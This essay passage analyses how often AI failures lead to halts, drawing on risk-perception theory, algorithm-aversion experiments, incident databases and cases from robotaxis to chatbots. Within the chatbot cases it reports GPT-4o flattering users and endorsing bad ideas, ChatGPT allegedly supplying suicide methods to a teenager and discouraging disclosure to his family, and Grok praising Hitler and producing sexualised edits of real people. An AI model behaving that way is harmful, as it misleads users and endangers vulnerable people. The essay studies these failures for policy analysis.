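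Chicago has a reason to commission one soon, because the pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it. The city can therefore reconsider the robots without waiting for another bus shelter to be broken. The companies will have to persuade the council that the robots are worth having as well as safe.

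## Why some failures get more attention than others

The videos of Chicago's broken bus shelters and of the Waymo trying to pass the police spread widely, although nobody was hurt. Most of the theory that explains this is older than driverless cars. It covers both mistakes people make about risk and sound reasoning about what one failure implies for future ones.

### Judging by what comes to mind

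People rarely have a count of how often something happens. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people instead judge frequency by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

In one study, people listened to the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some listeners recalled as many names as they could, an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Other listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. In a similar task, people judged whether letters such as K appear more often first or third in English words, and paying them to be accurate didn't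 help.

A crash on video, like a famous name, is easy to remember. Uneventful trips are harder to recall, so people who rely on memory tend to count failures without considering how many trips were made. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who overestimates the suicide risk of a depressed patient because suicidal patients who were severely depressed come to mind more easily than depressed patients who never attempted suicide. Three Waymo cars in a closure are likewise much easier to remember than any closure the cars handled correctly.

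There is less evidence about accidents. Tversky and Kahneman mostly appealed to readers' own experience that accidents seem more likely for a while after they see a car overturned by the road. If the effect is temporary, it better explains why a company stops its cars the next day than why they stay off the road for nine months.

Availability can also make people react too little. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of flood plains in which the people who managed property there seemed to think they needed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods. People cannot recall a kind of AI failure that has never happened, so they may underestimate how likely it is.

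### Accidents that seem to be warnings

A single death can cause more alarm than a hundred similar ones, and ease of recall doesn't explain why. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed research in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. *Dread* and *unfamiliarity* accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new or hard to observe. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded.

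Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as warnings. An accident's *signal value* is what it seems to reveal about future dangers. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, contrasts a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. The reactor accident may cause great public concern if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the reactor.

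Much of this difference in attention is sensible. Human drivers reportedly killed ten pedestrians around Phoenix in the week of Uber's crash, but those deaths could barely change anyone's estimate of how dangerous human drivers are, because that estimate rests on trillions of miles of driving. Uber's cars had driven so little that people could learn much more about them from one death. As evidence, that death deserved more attention than any of the other ten, even though the ten together were the greater harm.

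People can still misread a signal. Kasperson and colleagues list events alongside the messages the public might take from them. For example, when regulators announce that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with other risks, people may conclude that the officials don't care about those it will harm. Waymo regularly responds to near misses by citing its average injury rate, which could backfire in the same way even though the figures are good. This is a conjecture, since the list was an illustration, not a set of findings.

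### How alarm spreads

Few people see an accident themselves, so most of what the public knows about it has passed through other people. Kasperson and colleagues use the term amplification "station" for any person or group that passes on the news, including scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends. Each station ignores most of what it receives, interprets the rest with mental shortcuts such as availability, attaches values to it, checks that interpretation with its peers, and decides whether to act. It then passes on a changed message, which may be stronger or weaker than the one it received.

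The paper lists four features of coverage that can increase alarm: its volume, open disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation, and the images that certain words evoke. Heavy coverage can increase alarm even when every report is accurate, because repetition keeps one hazard in view and revives memories of earlier accidents.

The reaction to a failure has effects of its own. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, but it brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest parts of running a reactor. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then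 fell by more than 25%, regardless of producer.

*Social amplification* is a useful description of this process, but a weak theory. It allows for alarm to grow or to shrink, as it has for smoking and indoor radon, but doesn't predict which will happen. Kasperson and colleagues admitted this and called their framework "fledgling". They went too far, though, in denying that there is any "true" risk to compare with the public's perception. People can reasonably care about control and fairness as well as injuries, but a belief about how often cars hit pedestrians is still either right or wrong.

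Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how alarm can reinforce itself. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. Suppose residents A, B and C all say the site is causing cancer. D has no data of her own, but reasons that her friends can't all be wrong, so she believes them and tells others. Now E hears four worried people instead of three. This is an informational cascade, and joining one isn't irrational if you know little yourself.

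D can't tell how many of her friends investigated. Suppose she starts out 10% sure that the site is dangerous, and that someone who investigates is three times as likely to become alarmed if it is dangerous as if it is safe. If three friends investigated independently and all became alarmed, she should be 75% sure. If only A investigated and the others repeated what A said, she should be 25% sure.

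Some of the alarm may be insincere. In a second version of the example, C privately doubts the danger but agrees with A and B in public to avoid seeming stupid or callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade. D can't see C's doubts, so D treats C's agreement as further evidence of the danger. An official who thinks a waste spill is harmless may also make speeches and promote policies expressing deep concern about it. An *availability cascade* combines the two processes, usually after a striking event, and each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier for the next person to bring to mind.

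The same pressures can spread complacency, since people also hide their worries when worrying is unpopular. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes draw attention to a neglected problem, but their main cases are scares they considered excessive. Those cases can show how a cascade goes wrong, but not how often. Cascades are also hard to recognise from outside. The false reports of a halt to Glendale's delivery robots may have spread from one outlet to the other, or both outlets may have misread the same council vote.

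### Losing faith in a formula

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's error from the effect of the publicity around it. The best-known ones used a statistical formula rather than a robot. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people estimated how well business students had done on their course, and in the other two they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers.

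In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to compare the right answers with the formula's forecasts, a human's forecasts (usually their own), both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the formula's or the human's forecasts would determine a cash bonus. The formula was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the formula's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers.

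People who had watched the formula perform were nevertheless less likely to bet on it. Watching the human make bigger mistakes didn't significantly put people off the human. In the largest study, average confidence in the formula was 3.75 out of 5 among people who had seen neither perform and 3.34 among those who had seen only the formula. For the human, the equivalent figures were 2.92 and 2.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

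The fairest comparison is between people who saw both records and people who never saw the formula perform. The table shows the difference between these groups as a correlation calculated from the published test statistics. A value of 0 means seeing the formula perform made no difference to people's choice, and 1 means it completely determined their choice.

| Study | Task | People compared | Correlation between seeing the formula and rejecting it | The same, counting only viewers who saw it beat the human |
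|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students, against own forecasts | 271 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3a | Airlines, against own forecasts | 309 | 0.12 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| 3b | Repeat of 3a with a larger sample | 783 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Students, against another person's forecasts | 264 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The last column is the best evidence that people were making a mistake, because these participants had seen the formula do better and were still less willing to bet on it. But the size of the effect varies a lot. If choices split about evenly overall, an effect of 0.29 means roughly 33 percentage points fewer people chose the formula, and 0.11 means about 12 points fewer. The effect was smallest on the airline task, where the formula's advantage was greatest.

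The situations in these studies also differ from a robotaxi crash. Participants watched 10 or 15 ordinary errors rather than one shocking failure, and the worst outcome was a smaller bonus. The studies are better evidence about whether customers will keep using a system they have watched than about whether a city will ban it.

Later work supports the claim that trust drops, but not the claim that people generally dislike machines. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted computers too little and others in which they trusted them too much. It says researchers don't yet know how people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations. This is a large gap, since so much AI use now takes that form. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may have little tolerance for algorithms'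 mistakes because they want perfect predictions.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which people lost trust in algorithms faster after an error, regardless of how severe it was. If that holds for cars, a company might lose nearly as much trust after a near miss as after an injury. However, Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people did not penalise an algorithm more heavily than a human if the algorithm could learn from its errors.

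### From one government algorithm to another

A halt often depends on people generalizing from the system that failed to others like it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this generalization in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

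On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative American sample of 300 people (0.35) and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). Some later studies found larger gaps, up to about 0.65.

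This matters outside the laboratory because people may give up something useful. In another representative sample, 299 people read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most disability-benefit calculations wrong. Those who read about the algorithm were 0.27 standard deviations less willing to apply for benefits they might need in their own state if that state also used an algorithm.

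The effect disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision in the second state, with the algorithm assisting. They rated an error as no more likely than if a person did the whole job. Supervised operation might therefore be an acceptable intermediate step after a halt, though Uber's car in Tempe also had a human supervisor.

### When one failure should count against the rest

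Longoni and colleagues say that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. But people may be right to expect a second machine to fail after the first one does, because copies of a program tend to fail in the same ways, while two clerks in different states have very little in common.

A small calculation shows how much the answer depends on shared software. Suppose that each of two systems initially has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and an inspector then finds the fault in the first. Let *s* be the chance that the second runs the same program. The chance that the second has the fault is now:

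*s* + (1 − *s*) × 10%

The estimate for the second algorithm is 100% if the programs are certainly the same, 55% if *s* is one half, and 10% if they are certainly unrelated. So someone who says 55% for the second algorithm and 10% for the second clerk has made no error of reasoning, provided one half is a fair guess for *s*.

The participants seem to have reasoned roughly like this. In a study of 502 people, they rated government algorithms as much more alike than government employees (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). This perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failures. Everyone had read that 35–40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate on average, so different assumptions about the usual error rate are unlikely to explain the result.

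The next study, of 403 people, came closest to a direct test. Some participants read that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common. Without this information, the average rating was 5.28 for the second algorithm and 4.39 for the second person. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If people distrusted algorithms in general, the larger gap should have persisted despite the explanation. However, the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a bias of around half a point is still possible.

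Longoni and colleagues point out that real government systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies buy them from various contractors or build their own. The participants may well have been wrong to assume the systems were alike, but nobody had told them otherwise, and one paragraph corrected most of the error. If similarity is the standard, generalizing from one Waymo to every Waymo is good reasoning, but generalizing to another company's robotaxi requires some reason to think that they share a fault.

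To separate bias from sound inference, an experiment would have to tell participants how much software the two AI systems share, and give the two people in the human comparison an equivalent link, such as the same training manual. The AI and human cases would have to match in starting error rate, amount of past use, kind of failure and harm done. Researchers would also have to draw the systems from a set with known failure rates, so that they could compare each participant's answer with the correct one. None of the experiments described here does all of this. Longoni and colleagues varied the similarity of the algorithms and kept the error rate fixed, but they asked how likely Arkansas's algorithm was to fail, which had no right answer, and did not tell participants that any two systems ran the same program.

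In the formula studies, people judged a single formula, and many of them had seen its record next to the human's, so shared software doesn't explain the results. These studies are better evidence of a real bias against machines that err, though the bias was modest in the two airline studies.

### Blame, and the demand for safer cars

Distrusting a machine is different from blaming it, and Longoni and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged machines more leniently than humans, including work by Awad and colleagues (2020) and by Gill (2020) on harm to pedestrians. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had,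 they blamed the machine less than the human.

In Tempe, both the software and the operator had made mistakes. The experiment suggests that the public will tend to blame the software too little in such cases, whereas the usual worry is that people will overreact. If a robotaxi has no operator to blame, the same fault might cause more anger at the company.

People also expect a lot from driverless cars before anything has gone wrong. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) traced Americans' very high safety demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to the belief that they drive better than average. Most people can be safer than the average driver, because drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers cause far more than their share of crashes. A careful, sober driver would therefore take on more risk by switching to a driverless car that is only as safe as the average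 driver.

### What officials and executives do

The people in these experiments were mostly students, online workers and members of survey panels, who don't make decisions such as whether to halt a robotaxi service. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes slightly closer to studying such decision-makers by comparing the general public with a sample from West Point, the US military academy. The two groups failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm at almost the same rate, 45.1% and 44.4%. Some participants may have rejected the advice because they were confident in their first answer, and rejecting advice is very different from withdrawing a system after an accident.

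The evidence on serving officials comes from case histories. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the fumigant ethylene dibromide. According to Kasperson and colleagues, intense public concern about food and groundwater led the agency to concentrate on those sources of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Public attention had affected which risks the agency studied before it had to decide what to do about them.

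Officials in the AI cases were less easily swayed by striking footage. The California DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after it received the full video of the crash, and Chicago kept its delivery robots after both bus-shelter videos. These few well-known cases don't show how officials usually behave, but they are evidence against the idea that a vivid video is enough to halt a deployment.

Executives have responded to pressure on their reputation even when they had learned nothing new about the risk. Cruise, for example, paused operations nationally after the DMV's suspension because it wanted to win back public trust. That was a legitimate reason to stop, but anyone who took the pause as fresh evidence that the cars were dangerous was counting the same information twice.

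## How often AI failures lead to a halt

The Uber, Cruise and Waymo failures are poor evidence of what usually follows an AI failure, because people remember them partly for the halts that followed. A crash that changes nothing rarely gets a federal report or a hearing. Finding out how often failures lead to halts requires counting the halts in a list of failures chosen without regard to how they ended.

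Relying on famous cases can greatly distort an estimate of how often AI failures lead to a halt. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 failures lead to a halt, a rate of 5%, and that 10% of the failures that lead to a halt become well known, compared with 1% of the others. About 15 failures then become well known, and roughly a third of them (five) led to a halt. Someone who knew only about those 15 would overestimate the chance of a halt about sevenfold.

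### What the news databases contain

No complete list of AI failures exists, but several groups collect news reports of them. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, combined 9,705 entries from three collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository, and 7,027 from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses reported in one news article per entry, then gave each list up to five of 32 labels.

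The model found no AI incident, or no response to one, in 2,803 entries. Nine more were lost to a formatting error, which left 6,893. Two labels describe halts. "System and feature restrictions" covers disabling or withdrawing all or part of a product, and "usage and access limitations" covers pausing or limiting its use in particular places or settings. At least one of these labels appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the database.

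| Reported response | Share of classified entries (range across the three databases) |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or commercial restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

An entry can appear in several rows. Lawsuits, official action and investigations were all more common than restrictions.

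To measure how often a failure leads to a halt, the count should also include entries without a reported response. Including them lowers the overall share to between 14% and 18% and creates a gap between the databases. The share is at least 18% in the AI Incident Database, where people submit stories and editors review them, and at most 16% in the OECD's much larger collection. This gap would be expected if a more selective list contains a larger share of halts, although some of the OECD's articles with no reported response may not describe an incident at all.

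The labels don't match the idea of a halt very closely. One entry counted as a restriction because OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT answers personal questions and added reminders to take breaks. Another, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, counted because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product. The owner of the technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles, which were full of errors, but neither entry about this counted as a restriction.

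Two people independently labelled the same 300 entries. One marked 56 as involving system restrictions, the other marked 39, and the model marked 50. The overall share could therefore shift by several percentage points depending on how strictly the labeller defines a restriction.

Reading one article per entry also misses anything that happened after the article was written. The first version of the study stated that Air Canada had fully suspended its website chatbot after it misled a passenger about refunds. The revised version relies only on the articles in the databases, which mention only a plan to update the chatbot. The researchers also did not check whether organisations did what they announced. CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

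A larger problem is that most failures never reach the news. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that databases built on media reports miss minor events and over-represent high-profile ones. They found only 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. By IIHS's count, Cruise's cars alone had 50 crashes serious enough for a police report.

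A halt is itself news, so a failure that leads to one is more likely to enter a database. If the true rate were 5% and failures that led to a halt were four times as likely to be recorded, which is a guess, the databases would show about 17%, within the 14–18% they do show. Missing later halts lowers the recorded rate, but probably by less, so 14–18% is more likely to be too high than too low for AI failures in general.

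### Knowing who is responsible

You might expect halts to be more common when everyone knows whose system failed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for a similar pattern in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 48 of them, the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", meaning a public acknowledgement by the organisation that built or ran the system.

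Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official responses, so nearly all the tags were wrong. The rest quoted companies answering journalists or regulators, or described what victims, parents and lawmakers had done. One of the five was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Richards and colleagues complain that the official responses promised to learn from the failures without explaining what the companies had learned. A company can also issue an official response without halting its system.

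They conclude that having a known responsible party doesn't make a response more likely. One company had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. That is 16 of the 48 incidents with responses, where you would expect about 22, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Nobody knew who had built or run the system in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. Chance can't explain that gap, but most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people who wanted new laws and couldn't have switched anything off.

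The study therefore doesn't refute the idea that a halt needs an identifiable operator, but it suggests that having one isn't enough. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, for example, Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition but defended the technology and kept using it.

### Systems that organisations gave up

Two other studies started from systems that organisations had abandoned. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson and colleagues examined 40 cases and found a common path of six stages. Someone discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it. Critics and the owner then argue about it, the owner decides what to do, and the system ends. The stages can repeat, so abandonment often follows a long campaign rather than one shocking event.

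*Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) covers 61 cancelled government systems from several countries. The most common factor was the agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked, but protests, press investigations and lawsuits also contributed to many cancellations. New York's subway robot would fit that pattern well.

Neither study shows how likely a system is to be abandoned, because both left out the systems that survived. Finding that protesters had campaigned against half of the cancelled systems would be weak evidence that campaigns lead to cancellation if protesters had also campaigned against half of the systems still running.

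### Chatbots

The best-known chatbot halts covered one country, one feature or one version, and most of them began within days.

In March 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but maintained that it complied with European law. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, OpenAI restored the service that spring after fixing several of the violations, while the authority continued its investigation. The authority had published its conditions for lifting the order, such as clearer information for users and age checks, so outsiders could judge whether OpenAI had met them.

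In February 2024, Google voluntarily stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any pictures of people. Gemini had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because Google had overcorrected for racial bias, and Google had admitted that some historical images were inaccurate. The feature began to return about six months later. That is a long halt for a failure that injured nobody, but it did Google little harm because the rest of Gemini kept running.

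OpenAI moved even faster in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, which it could do quickly because the previous version was still available. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was off before the release, and that it had no specific test for flattery.

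xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, caused two separate scandals. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, and xAI stopped its text replies on X for a few days. Around the new year, users were getting Grok to undress photographs of real people, including children. In January 2026 xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but left the ability in place. Several days later it barred such edits of real people for everyone. Indonesia and Malaysia had meanwhile blocked Grok completely.

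| Case | Who ordered the halt | Scope | Time from alarm to halt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italian regulator | Italy | About ten days | Four weeks |
| Gemini, 2024 | Google | Images of people | A day or two | About six months |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | One update | Three days | Permanent for that version |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | Text replies on X | Same day | A few days |
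| Grok, January 2026 | xAI | Some image features | About two weeks | No announced end |
| Grok, January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Whole service in each country | About two weeks | Two to three weeks |

The amount of harm doesn't explain which failures led to halts. ChatGPT allegedly gave a 16-year-old details of suicide methods, and at times discouraged him from telling his family, before he died. His parents sued, and OpenAI promised stronger protections for teenagers but kept the service running. Withdrawing a bad update restored the version users had the week before, but no earlier version of ChatGPT was clearly safe for a suicidal teenager. OpenAI could still have restricted teenagers' access while it built those protections, which would also have been a narrow halt.

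The size of the financial loss doesn't explain which failures lead to a halt either. In 2023, Google's Bard made one factual error about a telescope in a promotional video, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Google announced an external testing programme and went ahead with the product.

### Deaths that halted little

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents in which a large technology company harmed users of a system it built and ran. In April 2024, NHTSA linked drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

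Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December by sending them a software update with more warnings, but their owners kept using Autopilot. NHTSA then opened another inquiry because some of the updated cars had also crashed. Tesla came closer to a halt in February 2023, when it stopped giving new customers its more ambitious Full Self-Driving software until it had fixed several faults, though existing users could keep using it.

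Uber stopped all its road tests after one death. Much of the difference between Uber's case and Tesla's comes from who was driving. Uber employed the operator in Tempe and owned the car, while Tesla's customers own their cars and are legally the drivers, so each crash could be blamed on one inattentive person. Richards and colleagues found that this defence was less effective after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. One journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to sell a system it admitted was unfinished.

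The regulators were not necessarily negligent in failing to halt Autopilot. Drivers have used it for billions of miles, and people driving without it would also have caused deaths over that distance. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on roads where crashes are rarer, so the number of deaths can't show whether the regulators were negligent.

Courts have similarly blamed users of chatbots. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five entries about lawyers whose court filings cited cases invented by AI tools. Judges fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in New York and made two firms pay $31,000 in California. None of the five entries records any restriction on the tools.

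### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States, and Apple Pay and several large banks had outages. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified network. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, adds that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier.

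The evidence for this explanation is better for some of the outages than for others. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank failures to botched patches. Administration officials said the outages weren't connected. But *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, blaming "new technology" installed on top of "really old computer systems", which is at least compatible with the patching explanation.

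If the explanation is right, AI tools contributed to a week of disruption that affected far more people than any robotaxi has. The FAA halted the planes but not the software, and neither Stanciuc nor Forlini reports that any bank or agency stopped using AI to look for flaws, or even slowed its patching.

Congress didn't propose a pause either. Members of both parties introduced a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Two senators wrote to the White House asking for a national effort against AI-enabled attacks. They acknowledged that testing and installing patches can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

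There is a good reason not to stop, because a flaw remains in the software whether or not a bank looks for it, and attackers have similar tools. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. But Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, thinks organisations are rushing because of a "theoretical risk".

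Both views could be right about different flaws. Organisations could install the urgent fixes at once and test the others in smaller batches, which would amount to a narrow halt. But staff would have to sort the flaws first, and they are already overwhelmed. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 employees, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to keep struggling with ageing systems as AI finds more serious flaws, so more such outages are likely.

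### What separates halts from non-halts

Four conditions seem to make a halt easier: one organisation can stop the system, a regulator can suspend it without a long procedure, there are striking images of the failure, and people have a cheap substitute.

| Case | One organisation could stop it | Regulator could suspend it quickly | Striking images | Cheap substitute | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
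| Waymo, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Freeway trips |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Service in one country |
| Gemini's images | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | One feature |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | No | Screenshots | Yes | One version |
| Chicago's delivery robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Yes, by software update | No | Sometimes | Yes | Nothing for existing users |
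| Patches for AI-found flaws | No | No | No | No | Nothing |

Images look like the weakest of the four. Italy's regulator acted without any, and Chicago kept its robots despite two popular videos. Images may affect how quickly organizations act more than whether they act, since Google and xAI both acted quickly after users spread embarrassing output.

A regulator's power matters most when the company would rather continue. The California DMV could restrict Waymo's permit first and hold a hearing later, and Italy's authority could act against ChatGPT while it was still investigating. Tesla needs no such permit for Autopilot. NHTSA generally has to gather evidence that a car has a safety defect, and the cars stay on the road in the meantime. Google and OpenAI stopped without an order because continuing would have embarrassed them and they lost little by stopping.

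Nearly every halt in the table involved a single operator and a cheap substitute, but so did the Tesla and Chicago cases, which did not end in a halt. These conditions seem to make a halt possible rather than cause one. Whoever can stop the system also has to see the failure as the system's fault and as a reason to stop. Tesla could point to inattentive drivers, and Chicago's mayor regarded the broken bus shelters as the kind of problem a pilot was meant to reveal.

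These cases can only suggest an explanation, because they too are well known and anyone choosing them already knows how they ended. To test it, researchers could draw incidents at random from a mandatory register, such as California's collision reports, and record the four conditions before finding out whether each deployment was halted. They would then need to follow each case for about a year, because a news article about a failure often appears before the decision to halt. If one failure in 20 leads to a halt, they would need about 2,000 incidents to have 100 halts to compare with the rest.

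## How large a reaction is justified

How often a failure ought to lead to a halt depends on how likely the system is to have a serious defect, and on what people lose if the decision to halt or continue is wrong. Even a complete register of failures and halts would not be enough to determine this.

### The bar for a halt

Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious defect. Let *d* be the extra harm each week from running a defective system instead of stopping it, and *b* the benefit lost each week by stopping a sound one. On average, a week of running costs *p* × *d*, and a week of stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *b*. Stopping is the better choice when the first is larger, which works out as:

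*p* > *b* / (*b* + *d*)

If *d* is nine times *b*, the bar is 10%. This was the bar for the imaginary robotaxi fleet with the suspect software update, because running the fleet with a faulty update would have caused nine times as many extra injury crashes as stopping it with a sound one.

Both quantities have to be in the same units, which is often the hardest part because missed rides and broken legs don't convert easily. People also disagree about whether an injury caused by a company's machine is worse than one caused by a driver. Someone who thinks it is can count the machine's injuries double and still use the rule.

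### What an investigation is worth

A halt protects people while it lasts, and it may also give engineers a chance to find out whether there is a defect. Doctors face a similar choice. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between.

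If engineers can study a fleet's recordings while the cars keep driving, a halt doesn't help them learn, so the bar for halting stays the same. The bar is much lower if they can only investigate with the system switched off. Suppose the investigation takes two weeks and always gives the right answer, and that a defect would otherwise go unnoticed for ten weeks. The loss from halting a sound system is 2*b*. The loss from running a defective one is 10*d*, or 90*b* if *d* is nine times *b*. The probability of a defect needed to justify a halt then falls from 10% to about 2% (2 ÷ 92).

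An investigation is useful only if its findings could change the decision. A National Academies text on diagnostic tests describes a patient whose chance of disease will be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% doesn't need the test. Likewise, a company that would restart its system whatever the engineers found gains no useful information from a halt.

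*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a laboratory that pauses AI development to do safety research. In its simplest case, a month of research removes about 8% of the danger in all later development, but waiting carries some danger of its own. With the paper's starting values, the research removes about 50 times as much danger as the wait adds, and a month's delay would still be worthwhile if research removed only 0.2% of the later danger. The calculation compares only dangers, leaving out any benefits the delay postpones. The result would also be different if the laboratory learned nothing during the month.

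### Halting a whole robotaxi fleet

Waymo's figures can be used to work out the bar for a real fleet. Waymo reported driving more than four million miles a week in a safety update published when its total was about 170 million miles. Over four million miles, a sound fleet would have about 2.7 injury crashes at the earlier rate of 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers would have about 15.1 at their rate of 3.77 per million miles. If every trip went back to a human driver, *b* would be the difference, 12.4 injury crashes a week.

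Not every trip would move to a human-driven car. *Substitution or Complement?* (2025), a review of research on ride-hailing and public transport, cites a survey of 380 people in San Francisco in which 33% of ride-hailing trips had replaced public transport. If a third of Waymo's miles went to buses and trains, and these caused no injury crashes, the replacement trips would cause about 10.1 injury crashes a week, reducing *b* to 7.4. Buses do injure people, so the true value of *b* is probably between 7.4 and the earlier figure.

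The bar then depends on how much worse a defect would make the cars.

| If the defect multiplies the fleet's injury crashes by | Bar if all trips return to human drivers | Bar if a third go to public transport |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never worth halting | 69% |
| 10 | 51% | 31% |
| 30 | 16% | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 3% |

The bars are high because the fleet starts out so much safer than what would replace it. A defect that made the cars five times as dangerous would still leave them slightly safer than human drivers, so halting the fleet would cause more injuries even if everyone were certain of the defect. (The company should of course still repair it.)

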